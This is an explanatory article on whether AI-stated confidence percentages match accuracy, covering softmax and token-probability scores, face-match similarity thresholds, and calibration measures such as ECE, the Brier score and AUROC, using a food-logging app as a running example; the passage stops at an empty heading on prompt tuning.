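# Calibration of AI-stated confidence: whether displayed percentages match accuracy, and how lay users read them

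## What does an AI mean by "80% confident", and where does the number come from?

Many AI systems attach a percentage to an answer as their stated confidence in it. Photo-tagging and face-matching services routinely return these percentages, and a chatbot will give one on request. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right.

Suppose a food-logging app labels a photo of noodles "pad thai, 80%". If the app is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% are right. The share of answers that are right is called the hit rate. The app is overconfident if only 60 of the 100 are right, and underconfident if 95 are. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, defines calibration the same way for image recognition, where 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 each should be 80% accurate.

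So the 80% describes a group of answers, since any one photo either shows pad thai or it doesn't. One wrong answer at 80% doesn't show that the number is wrong, because a calibrated app will misidentify about 20 of every 100 photos it labels with 80% confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the definition of calibration depends on the set of cases used to check it. An app could be calibrated on bright restaurant photos and badly overconfident on photos of leftovers in a dim kitchen.

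### Numbers that look like confidence

Interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) variously interpreted AI confidence as the probability of being correct, agreement among sources, or a sign that the AI had already checked its answer. Some of this confusion is understandable because systems also display other numbers on the same scale.

Overall accuracy is the easiest measure to confuse with stated confidence. Accuracy is one figure for the whole system, whereas stated confidence can change from photo to photo. An app that is right on 80% of all photos might show 97% for a plain banana and 45% for a brown stew. Average confidence can also differ from overall accuracy. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that held an AI's accuracy at 70% and showed different groups of people confidence scores that averaged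 60%, 70% or 80%, so only the 70% group saw scores that matched the accuracy on average.

Other scores measure how much of an answer is supported by source documents. Google sells developers a tool that compares a chatbot's answer with documents they supply. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the tool's "support score" runs from 0 to 1 and loosely approximates the fraction of claims that the documents support. If an answer makes ten claims and scores 0.8, roughly eight claims are supported and two aren't, so the chance that the whole answer is right may be close to zero. Supported claims can also be false. An answer that faithfully copies a supplied recipe can score 1 even if the recipe lists the wrong oil.

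An 80% confidence also doesn't measure how large a mistake would be. In the 20 wrong cases out of 100, the dish might be another stir-fried noodle dish with much the same nutrients, or it might be a curry with different ones. For a quantity such as grams of carbohydrate, the likely size of the error has to be given separately, usually as a range. For software that finds objects in street scenes, Küppers uses one uncertainty for what an object is and another for its position and size.

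### 80% sure of what?

A probability needs an event, something that will turn out either true or false. "Pad thai, 80%" seems to name one, but a food app usually shows more than a dish name, and the percentage may sit next to a whole panel of information. Consider three statements about the same photo:

- The dish is pad thai.
- The app has named every ingredient.
- The carbohydrate figure is within 10 g of the true value.

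These are different events, and their probabilities can be far apart. If an app has a 90% chance of naming each of five ingredients correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that it names all five correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The carbohydrate figure can be wrong even when the dish name is right, for example because the portion was larger than it looked. It can also be right by luck when the dish name is wrong. So even if an 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated for the dish name, someone who doses insulin by the carbohydrate figure still doesn't know how likely that figure is to be right.

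Even a single event needs a rule for what counts as right. A tester has to decide, for example, whether "stir-fried rice noodles" is a correct answer for pad thai. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, by default accept a trivia answer if it contains the reference answer or the reference contains it. They also tried exact matching, which is stricter. In object detection, the software draws a box around, say, a pedestrian, and the tester counts a hit if the box overlaps the true outline by enough. Küppers notes that calibration then depends on how much overlap the tester requires. If the tester requires more, some hits become misses while the confidence scores stay the same, so a detector that passed as calibrated may now count as overconfident.

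### Where the percentage comes from

**Softmax scores.** An image classifier computes a raw score, positive or negative, for each label in a fixed list. A function called softmax turns these scores into percentages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. With only three labels, the arithmetic for the noodle photo might go like this.

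| Label | Raw score | e to that power | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad thai | 3.0 | 20.1 | 80% |
| Lo mein | 1.2 | 3.3 | 13% |
| Pad see ew | 0.5 | 1.6 | 7% |

The results are positive and add up to 100%, like probabilities, but the calculation doesn't check them against how often the network is right. Doubling the raw scores (to 6.0, 2.4 and 1.0) would keep the dishes in the same order but raise the top label to 97%. Softmax also divides the full 100% among the listed labels whatever the photo shows. Even for a photo of laksa or a shoe, it would split the 100% among pad thai, lo mein and pad see ew, unless the developers had added a label for "none of these".

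Some services score each label separately, as its own yes-or-no question. *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, which covers Amazon's image-analysis service, gives the example of a beach photo that scores 99 for "Water" and 35 for "Palm Tree". These scores add up to more than 100, so they can't be shares of a single softmax total. Amazon describes this kind of score as the probability that the prediction is correct.

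**Token probabilities.** A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probabilities of the tokens in an answer can be combined into a confidence score. Suppose the model gives "pad" a probability of 0.85 and then "thai" 0.94. Their product is 0.80. Kim and Kang instead use the geometric mean, which for two tokens is the square root of the product, so that long answers don't score low merely for being long. Here it is 0.89. The same answer could therefore be shown as 80% or 89% confident, depending on a formula the user never sees.

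Token probabilities are also hard to interpret because each one applies to a specific wording. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of France. A model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability of any one of these strings is not the probability that the model will name Paris. The problem mostly goes away in multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the entire answer. Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang took answers that five open models had already given and measured the token scores of those same answers after two different prompts. The scores averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

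The simplest way to get a confidence percentage from a chatbot is to ask for one, which the model then writes in its reply. This is called **verbalized confidence**. It is often the only option for outsiders, because most deployed models don't expose their token probabilities (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*). The model generates the number token by token, like the rest of the answer, and one might suspect that it either carries no information or just restates the token probabilities.

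Kumaran and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internal workings can be inspected. Six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in the confidence the model wrote, while the model's internal state just after the end of the answer explained 38%. When the researchers transplanted that state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the written confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. So the number draws on some internal assessment that forms before the model reaches the confidence request. This makes the number informative about the answer, but answers marked "80% confident" still may not be correct 80% of the time.

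**Agreement among repeated answers.** Language models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. One way to get a percentage is to ask the question 50 times, group the replies that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share. If 40 of the 50 replies amount to "pad thai", the confidence is 80%. Nakkiran and colleagues use this procedure with 50 samples per question and, outside mathematics, a second language model to group the answers. It avoids the "It's Paris" problem but requires 50 answers instead of one. It also directly measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that has learned the wrong name for a dish can repeat it 50 times out of 50 and score 100%.

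Some percentages are similarity scores rather than probabilities, and face matching is the clearest case. According to AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, the service crops each face from its image, converts it into a list of numbers (a "face vector"), compares the two vectors and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer, not the service, decides what counts as a match by picking a threshold and treating every pair above it as the same person. AWS gives 95 as an example for identity checks, where people have a reason to impersonate others, and 80 for sorting holiday videos. It advises customers to find their own value by testing thresholds on pairs of images they have labelled themselves.

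Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its Face service says that a recognition confidence score of 0.9 "does not mean there is a 90% chance" of a match. Yet Microsoft's *Using Face Check with Verified ID*, the guide to a preview product built on the same service, calls the confidence score a "probability percentage" and the likelihood that the photo matches the user. The two descriptions can't both be right, and the Transparency Note's fits the way the score works. The guide itself describes comparing the score with an adjustable cutoff, set to 70 by default, and explains that a higher cutoff lets in fewer impostors but turns away more genuine users.

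A similarity score can't be read as a probability, because the chance that a match is genuine depends on how many strangers were in the comparison. AWS reports an outside test on good-quality photos at a threshold of 95. Even in the demographic group with the worst result, only about one pair of strangers in 800,000 scored above that threshold. That makes a match nearly certain when checking one selfie against one passport, but in a search of a large collection, every extra face is another chance of a lookalike. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union compared photos of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and found 28 incorrect matches. That is about one for every 480,000 comparisons, but it affected roughly one member in twenty. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99 or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* quotes Amazon's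 reply that the default threshold of 80% suits general uses but not public safety. AWS recommends 99% where highly accurate matches are important.

### Why none of these is calibrated automatically

Softmax scores and token probabilities should be the best calibrated, because training adjusts them directly. Ordinary training penalizes a model more when it gives the correct answer a lower probability. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could reduce its penalty just by lowering its confidence on that group, and training should find such an easy improvement. They argue that this is why language models are often well calibrated after this first stage of training, at least when they answer without reasoning step by step.

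The argument doesn't apply to most products. It concerns performance on cases like the training data, and a network can fit its training examples too closely. A classifier that already labels every training photo correctly can still reduce its penalty by raising its confidence from 90% to 99%. New photos are harder, so its accuracy drops while its confidence stays high. Küppers names this overfitting as a major reason for miscalibration. Chatbots also go through a second stage of training, in which developers often reward the model for preferred answers. That reward doesn't necessarily favour accurate probabilities, and Nakkiran and colleagues give no theoretical reason to expect the model to stay calibrated after this stage.

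The remaining numbers are less closely tied to the hit rate. Unless developers specifically train a model for it, the answers it labels "80%" may not be right 80% of the time. Agreement among repeated answers tracks accuracy only to the extent that the model's mistakes vary between attempts. Designers did not intend similarity scores to match a hit rate. Checking whether any of these numbers is calibrated requires comparing it with how often the answers are correct, using measures such as expected calibration error and the Brier score.

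A confidence score can be poorly calibrated and still be useful, because calibration differs from discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. An app that shows 70% on every photo it labels and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users decide which labels to double-check. Another app might show 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong. Its 95% is badly miscalibrated because those labels are never right, but a user who learned the pattern could catch every error.

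Kim and Kang's two readings of the same answers show that the two properties can vary independently in real models. After the bare question, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one only 57% of the time, compared with 76% after the original prompt (chance would give 50%). The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 31 percentage points in both cases, though the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt.

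## How is stated confidence checked against accuracy?

To check calibration, a tester needs many answers and a way to look up which of them are right. Written as a formula, the condition for a calibrated system is

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

for every confidence p that it gives. The left side is the probability that an answer is right, given that its stated confidence is p. The condition applies to each level separately, so an app can meet it at 60% and fail it at 95%.

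Suppose a tester shows a food app 100 photos and knows which dish is in each. For simplicity, the app uses only three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Photos | Right | Hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | none |

The app is right on 72 of the 100 photos, but its confidence averages 82%. Its confidence is higher than its accuracy at the two higher confidence levels and matches it at the lowest.

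The photos should be new to the app, which is hard to arrange. In *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets*, Lian (2026) tested a model that estimates the weight of cafeteria dishes. In one randomly drawn test set, 84% of the dishes had a near-duplicate in the training data, because the dataset's makers had often photographed the same plate several times as they added food. The model came within 10% of the true weight on 58% of the dishes with a near-duplicate and on 40% of the rest. A test set like this inflates the hit rate, so an overconfident system can appear calibrated.

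### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the hit rate (vertical axis) against stated confidence (horizontal axis). A perfectly calibrated system's points all fall on the diagonal. The food app has three points, at (95, 85), (80, 65) and (60, 60). The first two are below the diagonal, which means overconfidence, and the third is on it. Points above the diagonal would mean underconfidence.

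Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and hit rate, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.10

So the app's stated confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average. *Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training better-calibrated classifiers, describes ECE as the average vertical gap between the reliability diagram's curve and the diagonal. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident app could also have an ECE of 0.10.

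Most classifiers produce values such as 91.3% that rarely repeat, so there are no ready-made groups. Testers therefore sort the answers into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and compare the mean confidence in each bin with its hit rate. In general form,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |hit rate_b − mean confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all bins.

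An average can hide a large gap in one bin. For uses where large errors are harmful, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. For the food app, it is 15 points. *Socrates Loss* omits this measure because a bin with very few answers can determine the result. With three answers at 70% confidence, for instance, the hit rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

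### The Brier score

The Brier score uses each answer separately, so it doesn't need bins. The tester counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts the stated confidence, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squared differences, so lower is better. A right answer at 95% adds (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 to the total, and a wrong one adds (0 − 0.95)² = 0.9025, or 361 times as much. Over the 100 photos, the squared differences add up to 5.5 for the 95% group, 10.0 for the 80% group and 4.8 for the 60% group. The total is 20.3, which gives a Brier score of 0.203.

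A system gets its best (lowest) expected Brier score by giving the true probability. Scores with this property are called proper scores. The app was right on only 65% of the photos it labelled 80%, and their average Brier score was 0.25. If it had shown 65% on those photos, the average would have been 0.2275.

The drawback is that the Brier score mixes calibration with other things. Researchers on forecasting, where Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) place the origins of the subject in *V-ECE*, worked out how to separate them. For the food app, the Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability:

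- **Uncertainty** is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. It depends only on the overall hit rate and is largest when half the answers are right.
- **Resolution** is 0.4 × 0.13² + 0.4 × 0.07² + 0.2 × 0.12² = 0.0116. It measures how far the hit rates of the groups (85%, 65% and 60%) lie from the overall 72%. More resolution lowers the Brier score.
- **Reliability** is 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.0130. It is the average squared gap between confidence and hit rate. Despite the name, a low value is good.

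Together they give 0.2016 − 0.0116 + 0.0130 = 0.203.

A second app names the same dishes but shows 72% on every photo. Since 72 of its 100 answers are right, its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.2016, slightly better than the first app's 0.203. A buyer going by either number would choose the second app, although its constant percentage is useless for spotting errors. The first app's percentages are too high, but its answers labeled 95% are right more often than those labeled 60%.

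The first app's problem is also easier to fix. If its developers replaced 95% with 85% and 80% with 65%, reliability would drop to 0 and the Brier score to 0.190, which is better than the second app's. Correction methods such as temperature scaling are designed to make this kind of adjustment. The second app has no resolution because it shows only one percentage, and changing that percentage would not create any.

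### Measuring discrimination with AUROC

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counting as half.

The food app has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which makes 2,016 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 956 pairs, and the two tie in 664. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (956 + 332) / 2,016, or about 0.64. The app that always shows 72% produces only ties and gets 0.5, as random numbers would. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

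AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It would still be 0.64 if the food app showed 9%, 8% and 6% instead of 95%, 80% and 60%, even though those percentages would be far too low. Users need to know both AUROC and ECE, because AUROC can't detect overconfidence and ECE can't detect when an app shows the same uninformative percentage for every answer.

### What can go wrong with ECE

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) criticized ECE, by then the default measure, in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. They compared many variants on five image datasets and found that the choice of variant drastically changed which correction method came out best.

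Wide confidence bins group answers with quite different confidence, while narrow ones contain too few answers for a stable hit rate. Nixon and colleagues pointed out that image classifiers give very high confidence most of the time, so one or two of the usual equal-width bins determine nearly the whole result. They recommended using bins with equal numbers of answers.

Language models have a similar problem because they favour a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. For the same set of GPT-5.2's multiple-choice answers and stated confidences, the ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, but 0.051 with 10 bins of equal size. Two published ECEs of 0.05 and 0.10 may therefore differ only because the testers drew the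 bins differently.

Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out. Suppose 18 of the 20 photos labelled 60% had been right instead of 12. The app would be underconfident by 30 points at that level, and its ECE would be 0.16. But if the tester used one wide bin for everything from 60% to 80%, that bin would contain 60 photos with an average confidence of 73.3%, and 44 of them would be right, which is also 73.3%. The bin would show no gap and the ECE would fall to 0.04, even though stated confidence would differ from accuracy at every level the app uses.

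ECE is usually computed using only the confidence of the label the classifier picks, but the other labels can matter too. Nixon and colleagues gave the example of a doctor who cares about the second or third most likely disease. Someone with a peanut allergy might likewise care about a 30% chance of satay when the top label is a harmless curry.

ECE also pools all labels, so errors on different labels can cancel out. Nixon and colleagues applied a correction method to a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. ECE fell by about 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error computed separately for each label fell by only about 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181.

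### How many answers are enough?

In the example, the AI was right about 34 of the 40 photos it labelled 95%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 71% to 93%. The stated confidence of 95% is just above that interval, so the AI is probably overconfident, by anywhere from 2 to 24 points. The 60% group looks perfectly calibrated, with 12 of 20 right, but its true hit rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

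Chance also raises ECE. Even if an app is perfectly calibrated, the hit rate in a small group will rarely equal the stated confidence exactly, and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error. A perfectly calibrated app tested on 100 photos, split 40, 40 and 20 as above, would have an average ECE of about 0.05 from chance alone, which is about half of the food app's 0.10.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They simulated classifiers whose true calibration error they had set, with confidence scores distributed like those of real image classifiers. In one simulation, the classifier was perfectly calibrated and each test had 200 answers. Over a million repetitions, ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large.

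They also worked out how much data a tester needs to detect miscalibration. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. These thresholds come from one family of simulated classifiers and a version of ECE that squares the gaps, so they are rough guides for other cases. They still suggest that a few hundred photos can be enough to detect a badly overconfident app, but not to confirm that an app is well calibrated.

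Equal-sized bins reduced the upward bias in their simulations but didn't remove it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a squared version of ECE, the bias becomes negligible only when there are far fewer bins than answers.

Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins. They learn a function that corrects stated confidence, then measure how much the correction improves a score on answers not used to learn it. A large improvement means the original confidence was badly calibrated. In the food app example, replacing 95% with 85% and 80% with 65% improved the Brier score by 0.013, which is exactly the reliability term. A learned function usually falls somewhat short of the best possible correction, so the method tends to underestimate the error, whereas ordinary ECE tends to overestimate it. Berta and colleagues also prove that no method can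 avoid such bias in general, even in the simplest setting.

Some testers now report several estimates side by side. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports ECE with 10 bins, with 15, and with the cube root of the number of answers, rounded down (4 bins for 100 photos). It uses both bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of answers. It also reports a smoothed version without bins, with an uncertainty range from recomputing the result on 1,000 random resamples of the answers. If one system is better calibrated than another by all these estimates, the binning probably isn't responsible.

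### Comparing systems with different accuracy

Suppose two apps show 95% confidence on every photo, but one is right on 90% of photos and the other on 70%. The first has an ECE of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.093, and the second has an ECE of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.273. The first looks far better calibrated, although neither app distinguishes easy photos from hard ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a system that is always highly confident can get a deceptively good ECE when its accuracy is high.

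In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and is right with frequency a. Its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). If q stays fixed, higher accuracy improves the Brier score whenever q is above 0.5, and it improves ECE whenever the model is overconfident. The researchers found the same pattern in real language models. Across 40 comparisons, the larger a model's lead in accuracy, the larger its lead in ECE tended to be (correlation −0.67, negative because a lower ECE is better).

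Their remedy, Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation or ACE, compares two models in three ways:

- The first uses only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so their accuracy is identical.
- The second keeps all the answers but gives more weight to the stronger model's wrong answers and less to its right ones, until its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's.
- The third has both models rate the same pool of candidate answers, including each other's.

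Yang and colleagues compared the calibration of large and small versions of the same open models, and of models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. They used five sets of questions and three ways of obtaining confidence. The model that looked better calibrated often changed, and in some settings the ranking reversed in 53% of the comparisons by size and 65% of those by reasoning mode. The same model ranked first under all three methods in only 28.3% of the 120 cases ranked by expected calibration error (ECE).

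However, a reversal doesn't always mean the original ranking was wrong. For example, a model that shows 90% on every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, while a weaker model that shows 75% and is right 70% of the time is overconfident by 5 points. If ACE's second method weights the first model's accuracy down to 70%, that model appears overconfident by 20 points and ranks below the weaker one, whose gap is 5 points.

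The choice of comparison depends on what the tester wants to know. Ordinary ECE suits someone choosing a food app who wants to know whether answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time on their own photos. ACE is more informative for a researcher studying whether larger models are better at recognizing their own mistakes, because that ability has to be separated from accuracy. Yang and colleagues recommend the weighted comparison as the default, with the first method as a check on it.

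In *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to sort texts into categories. The models were more accurate than logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method known for good calibration, but remained markedly overconfident. The researchers propose a "balanced" Brier score for such cases.

### The same answers can produce different winners

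Researchers disagree about whether a language model's verbalized confidence or its token probabilities are the better guide to accuracy. Kim and Kang changed the prompt while keeping the answers fixed, and found that the better guide can depend on the prompt used to read the token probabilities.

Verbalized confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.57 for token probabilities after the bare question and 0.76 for token probabilities after the original prompt, which had produced the answers.

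The experiment covered 20 combinations of model and question set. When the prompt contained only the question, the absolute difference in AUROC between the two kinds of confidence averaged 0.145, and changing the prompt shifted the difference by 0.189. For ECE, the average difference was 0.304 and the shift was 0.287. On each measure, the kind of confidence that scored better changed by a statistically clear margin in 8 of the 20 combinations.

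The rule for marking answers also mattered. In 15 of the combinations, Kim and Kang also tried accepting only exact matches, which lowered accuracy by about 11 points on average. After the bare question, this moved the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favour of token probabilities. Token probabilities had mostly been below accuracy and verbalized confidence above it, so lowering accuracy brought it closer to token probabilities and further from verbalized confidence. After the original prompt, both kinds of confidence were already too high, and the stricter rule moved the comparison by only 0.005.

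The main experiment used fairly small open models, but the effect of the prompt also appeared in four larger ones. Kim and Kang recommend that researchers publish the full prompt, the marking rule and the binning method, and report AUROC alongside ECE. Without those details, a claim that one kind of confidence is better calibrated is hard to interpret.

### Testing confidence in grams

An estimate of a quantity is almost never exactly right. If a dish weighs 212 g, an estimate of 205 g is strictly wrong but good enough for most purposes. There are two common ways to test confidence in such estimates.

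One way to check confidence in a numerical estimate is to choose a tolerance and count every estimate within it as correct. Lian asked Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, to estimate the weight of the food in a photo and to give the probability that its total was within 50 g of the true weight. This turns the estimate into a yes-or-no event, so reliability diagrams, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC can all be used. On 502 weighed cafeteria dishes, 60.4% of the model's estimates were within 50 g. If the model were calibrated on those dishes, its stated confidence would average about 60%, and about 80% of the estimates it gave with 80% confidence would be within 50 g.

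How useful a confidence percentage is depends on the tolerance. An error of 50 g is half the weight of a 100 g snack but a tenth of a 500 g meal. An app that reports 90% confidence that its estimate is within 50 g may report much lower confidence for 20 g, so percentages from two apps are comparable only if they use the same tolerance.

The second test applies to systems that give a range, such as "180 to 240 g, with 90% confidence". Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the range, so for 90% ranges it should be close to 90%. Lower coverage means the ranges are too narrow and the system is overconfident, and higher coverage means they are wider than necessary. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) applies this test to language models, using questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. As the required confidence rose, the models' coverage often levelled off well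 below it.

Coverage for Lian's own weight-estimating model depended on where the photos came from. His 90% range for each photo ran from the estimate divided by 1.35 to the estimate multiplied by 1.35, so an estimate of 100 g had a range of 74 to 135 g. He chose 1.35 based on the model's errors on dishes held out during training. Coverage was 89.8% on other dishes from the same cafeteria, but 32.1%, 49.3% and 0.9% on three collections of photos from elsewhere.

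Testers have to check the width of ranges as well as their coverage, because a range of 0 to 5 kg would include nearly every meal. A second version of Lian's model, trained and calibrated partly on photos from the first of those outside collections, raised coverage there from 32.1% to 88.7%, but the typical width of the ranges also rose, from 58 g to 156 g. *LLMs are Overconfident* recommends an interval score, a proper score that rewards narrow ranges and penalizes those that miss the true value.

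Ranges can also have good coverage but poor discrimination. Lian's method uses the same factor for every photo, so two dishes with the same estimated weight get the same range, even if one is a clearly visible apple and the other is a stew with hidden ingredients. This is like showing 72% on every photo. Suppose 80 of 100 meals are simple and 20 are mixed dishes, and the ranges contain the true weight for 78 of the simple meals but only 12 of the mixed dishes. Overall coverage is 90%, but the ranges miss the true weight for two in five mixed dishes, so they would be less reliable for someone who mostly eats stews and casseroles.

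## Are the percentages from image classifiers accurate?

Whether an image classifier's percentages match its accuracy depends on the model, its training and what is in the photo. Many classifiers of the 2010s were overconfident, while some of the most accurate recent ones are underconfident. The same model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4 percentage points on photos of dishes and 28 on photos of aircraft.

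### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared an old network with a newer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photos in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an ECE of 4.9 points, and its average confidence was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much too high and its ECE was 16.5 points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 5.5 points. Most of the networks tested had an ECE of 4 to 10 points. A network that read house numbers had an ECE of 0.4 points, but it misread only 2% of the photos, so it had little room to be overconfident.

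The likely cause is overfitting, since a network that already labels its training photos correctly can still lower its penalty by raising its confidence. The usual penalty is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Suppose a classifier with two labels is right on every training photo at 90% confidence. Its average loss is 0.105, and raising its confidence to 99% cuts that to 0.010. On new photos, where it is right only 70% of the time, the same change raises the loss from 0.76 to 1.39. Training doesn't use the new photos, so the higher loss on them doesn't keep the confidence from rising.

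Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet whose log loss on test photos got worse late in training, while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the version with the fewest wrong labels will therefore keep an overconfident one. Deeper and wider networks also had higher expected calibration error (ECE), as did networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, although Guo and colleagues didn't claim to have shown causation.

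In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 models from 16 families and found that some of the newest designs were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. The earlier results had suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks became more accurate. The better-calibrated designs included the Vision Transformer (ViT), which adapts an architecture from language models. The amount of training data didn't explain the difference, and the researchers suspected that the architecture mattered more. When they increased the photos in one ResNet-based model's initial training from 1.3 million to 300 million, its ECE after a standard correction stayed at about 1.8 points.

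*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three older and three newer architectures on ImageNet and found that all three newer ones were underconfident, meaning their confidence was lower than their accuracy. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of the photos, compared with 81.8% for a ViT, but its ECE was also higher, at 9.4 points compared with 3.8.

Training techniques meant to prevent overconfidence may be part of the reason some classifiers are underconfident. One of them, label smoothing, lowers the training target for the correct label from 100% to about 90% at a common setting with 1,000 labels. A network that learns to give 90% even on photos it almost never gets wrong will be underconfident on them.

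A model's architecture alone is a poor guide to its calibration. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports that ConvNeXt was better calibrated than ViT on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues found otherwise, perhaps because the two teams tested versions with different training. Results on web photos also may not carry over to other kinds of images. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet and ConvNeXt, were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether the models were old or new.

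Starting from a foundation model, a large model already trained on a broad collection of images, does seem to improve calibration. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks, including reading mammograms and identifying animals in wildlife photos. Those that started from a foundation model were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that more training data made no difference, because even the smallest collection in that experiment had 1.3 million photos, far more than many medical datasets contain.

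For a developer choosing between models, accuracy may matter more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.9 points lower. They assumed the system could hand low-confidence photos to a person at a fixed cost. The more accurate model cost less overall as long as the system handed over no more than about 70% of the photos.

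### How CLIP produces a percentage

CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches images to text, is a useful case because researchers have measured its calibration on many kinds of photos, before and after further training. It learned from images paired with text, so it has no fixed list of labels. The developer supplies the list and puts each label into a template, such as "a photo of a pad thai". CLIP turns the photo and each of these phrases into lists of numbers (vectors) and measures how similar the photo's vector is to each phrase's. It then multiplies the similarities by 100 and applies softmax. For a photo of noodles, the result might be:

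| Label | Similarity | Times 100 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad thai | 0.270 | 27.0 | 80% |
| Lo mein | 0.254 | 25.4 | 16% |
| Pad see ew | 0.240 | 24.0 | 4% |

The similarities differ by only a few hundredths, so the multiplier has a large effect. If it were 50 instead of 100, the confidence in pad thai would be 60%.

Minderer and colleagues found that CLIP was well calibrated given its accuracy, without training on ImageNet's labels. The multiplier probably helps explain this, because it was set during CLIP's original training on a wide variety of images and text. CLIP also hadn't made repeated passes over a small set of labelled photos, a kind of training in which confidence tends to rise more than accuracy.

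Other versions of CLIP are less well calibrated. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) attributes the good result mainly to models trained on one dataset, WIT, and reports that CLIP models can have a higher ECE than standard classifiers. The CLIP models in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* were overconfident on both ordinary ImageNet photos and a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found that CLIP's calibration got worse as the part that processes images got larger.

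### What prompt tuning changes

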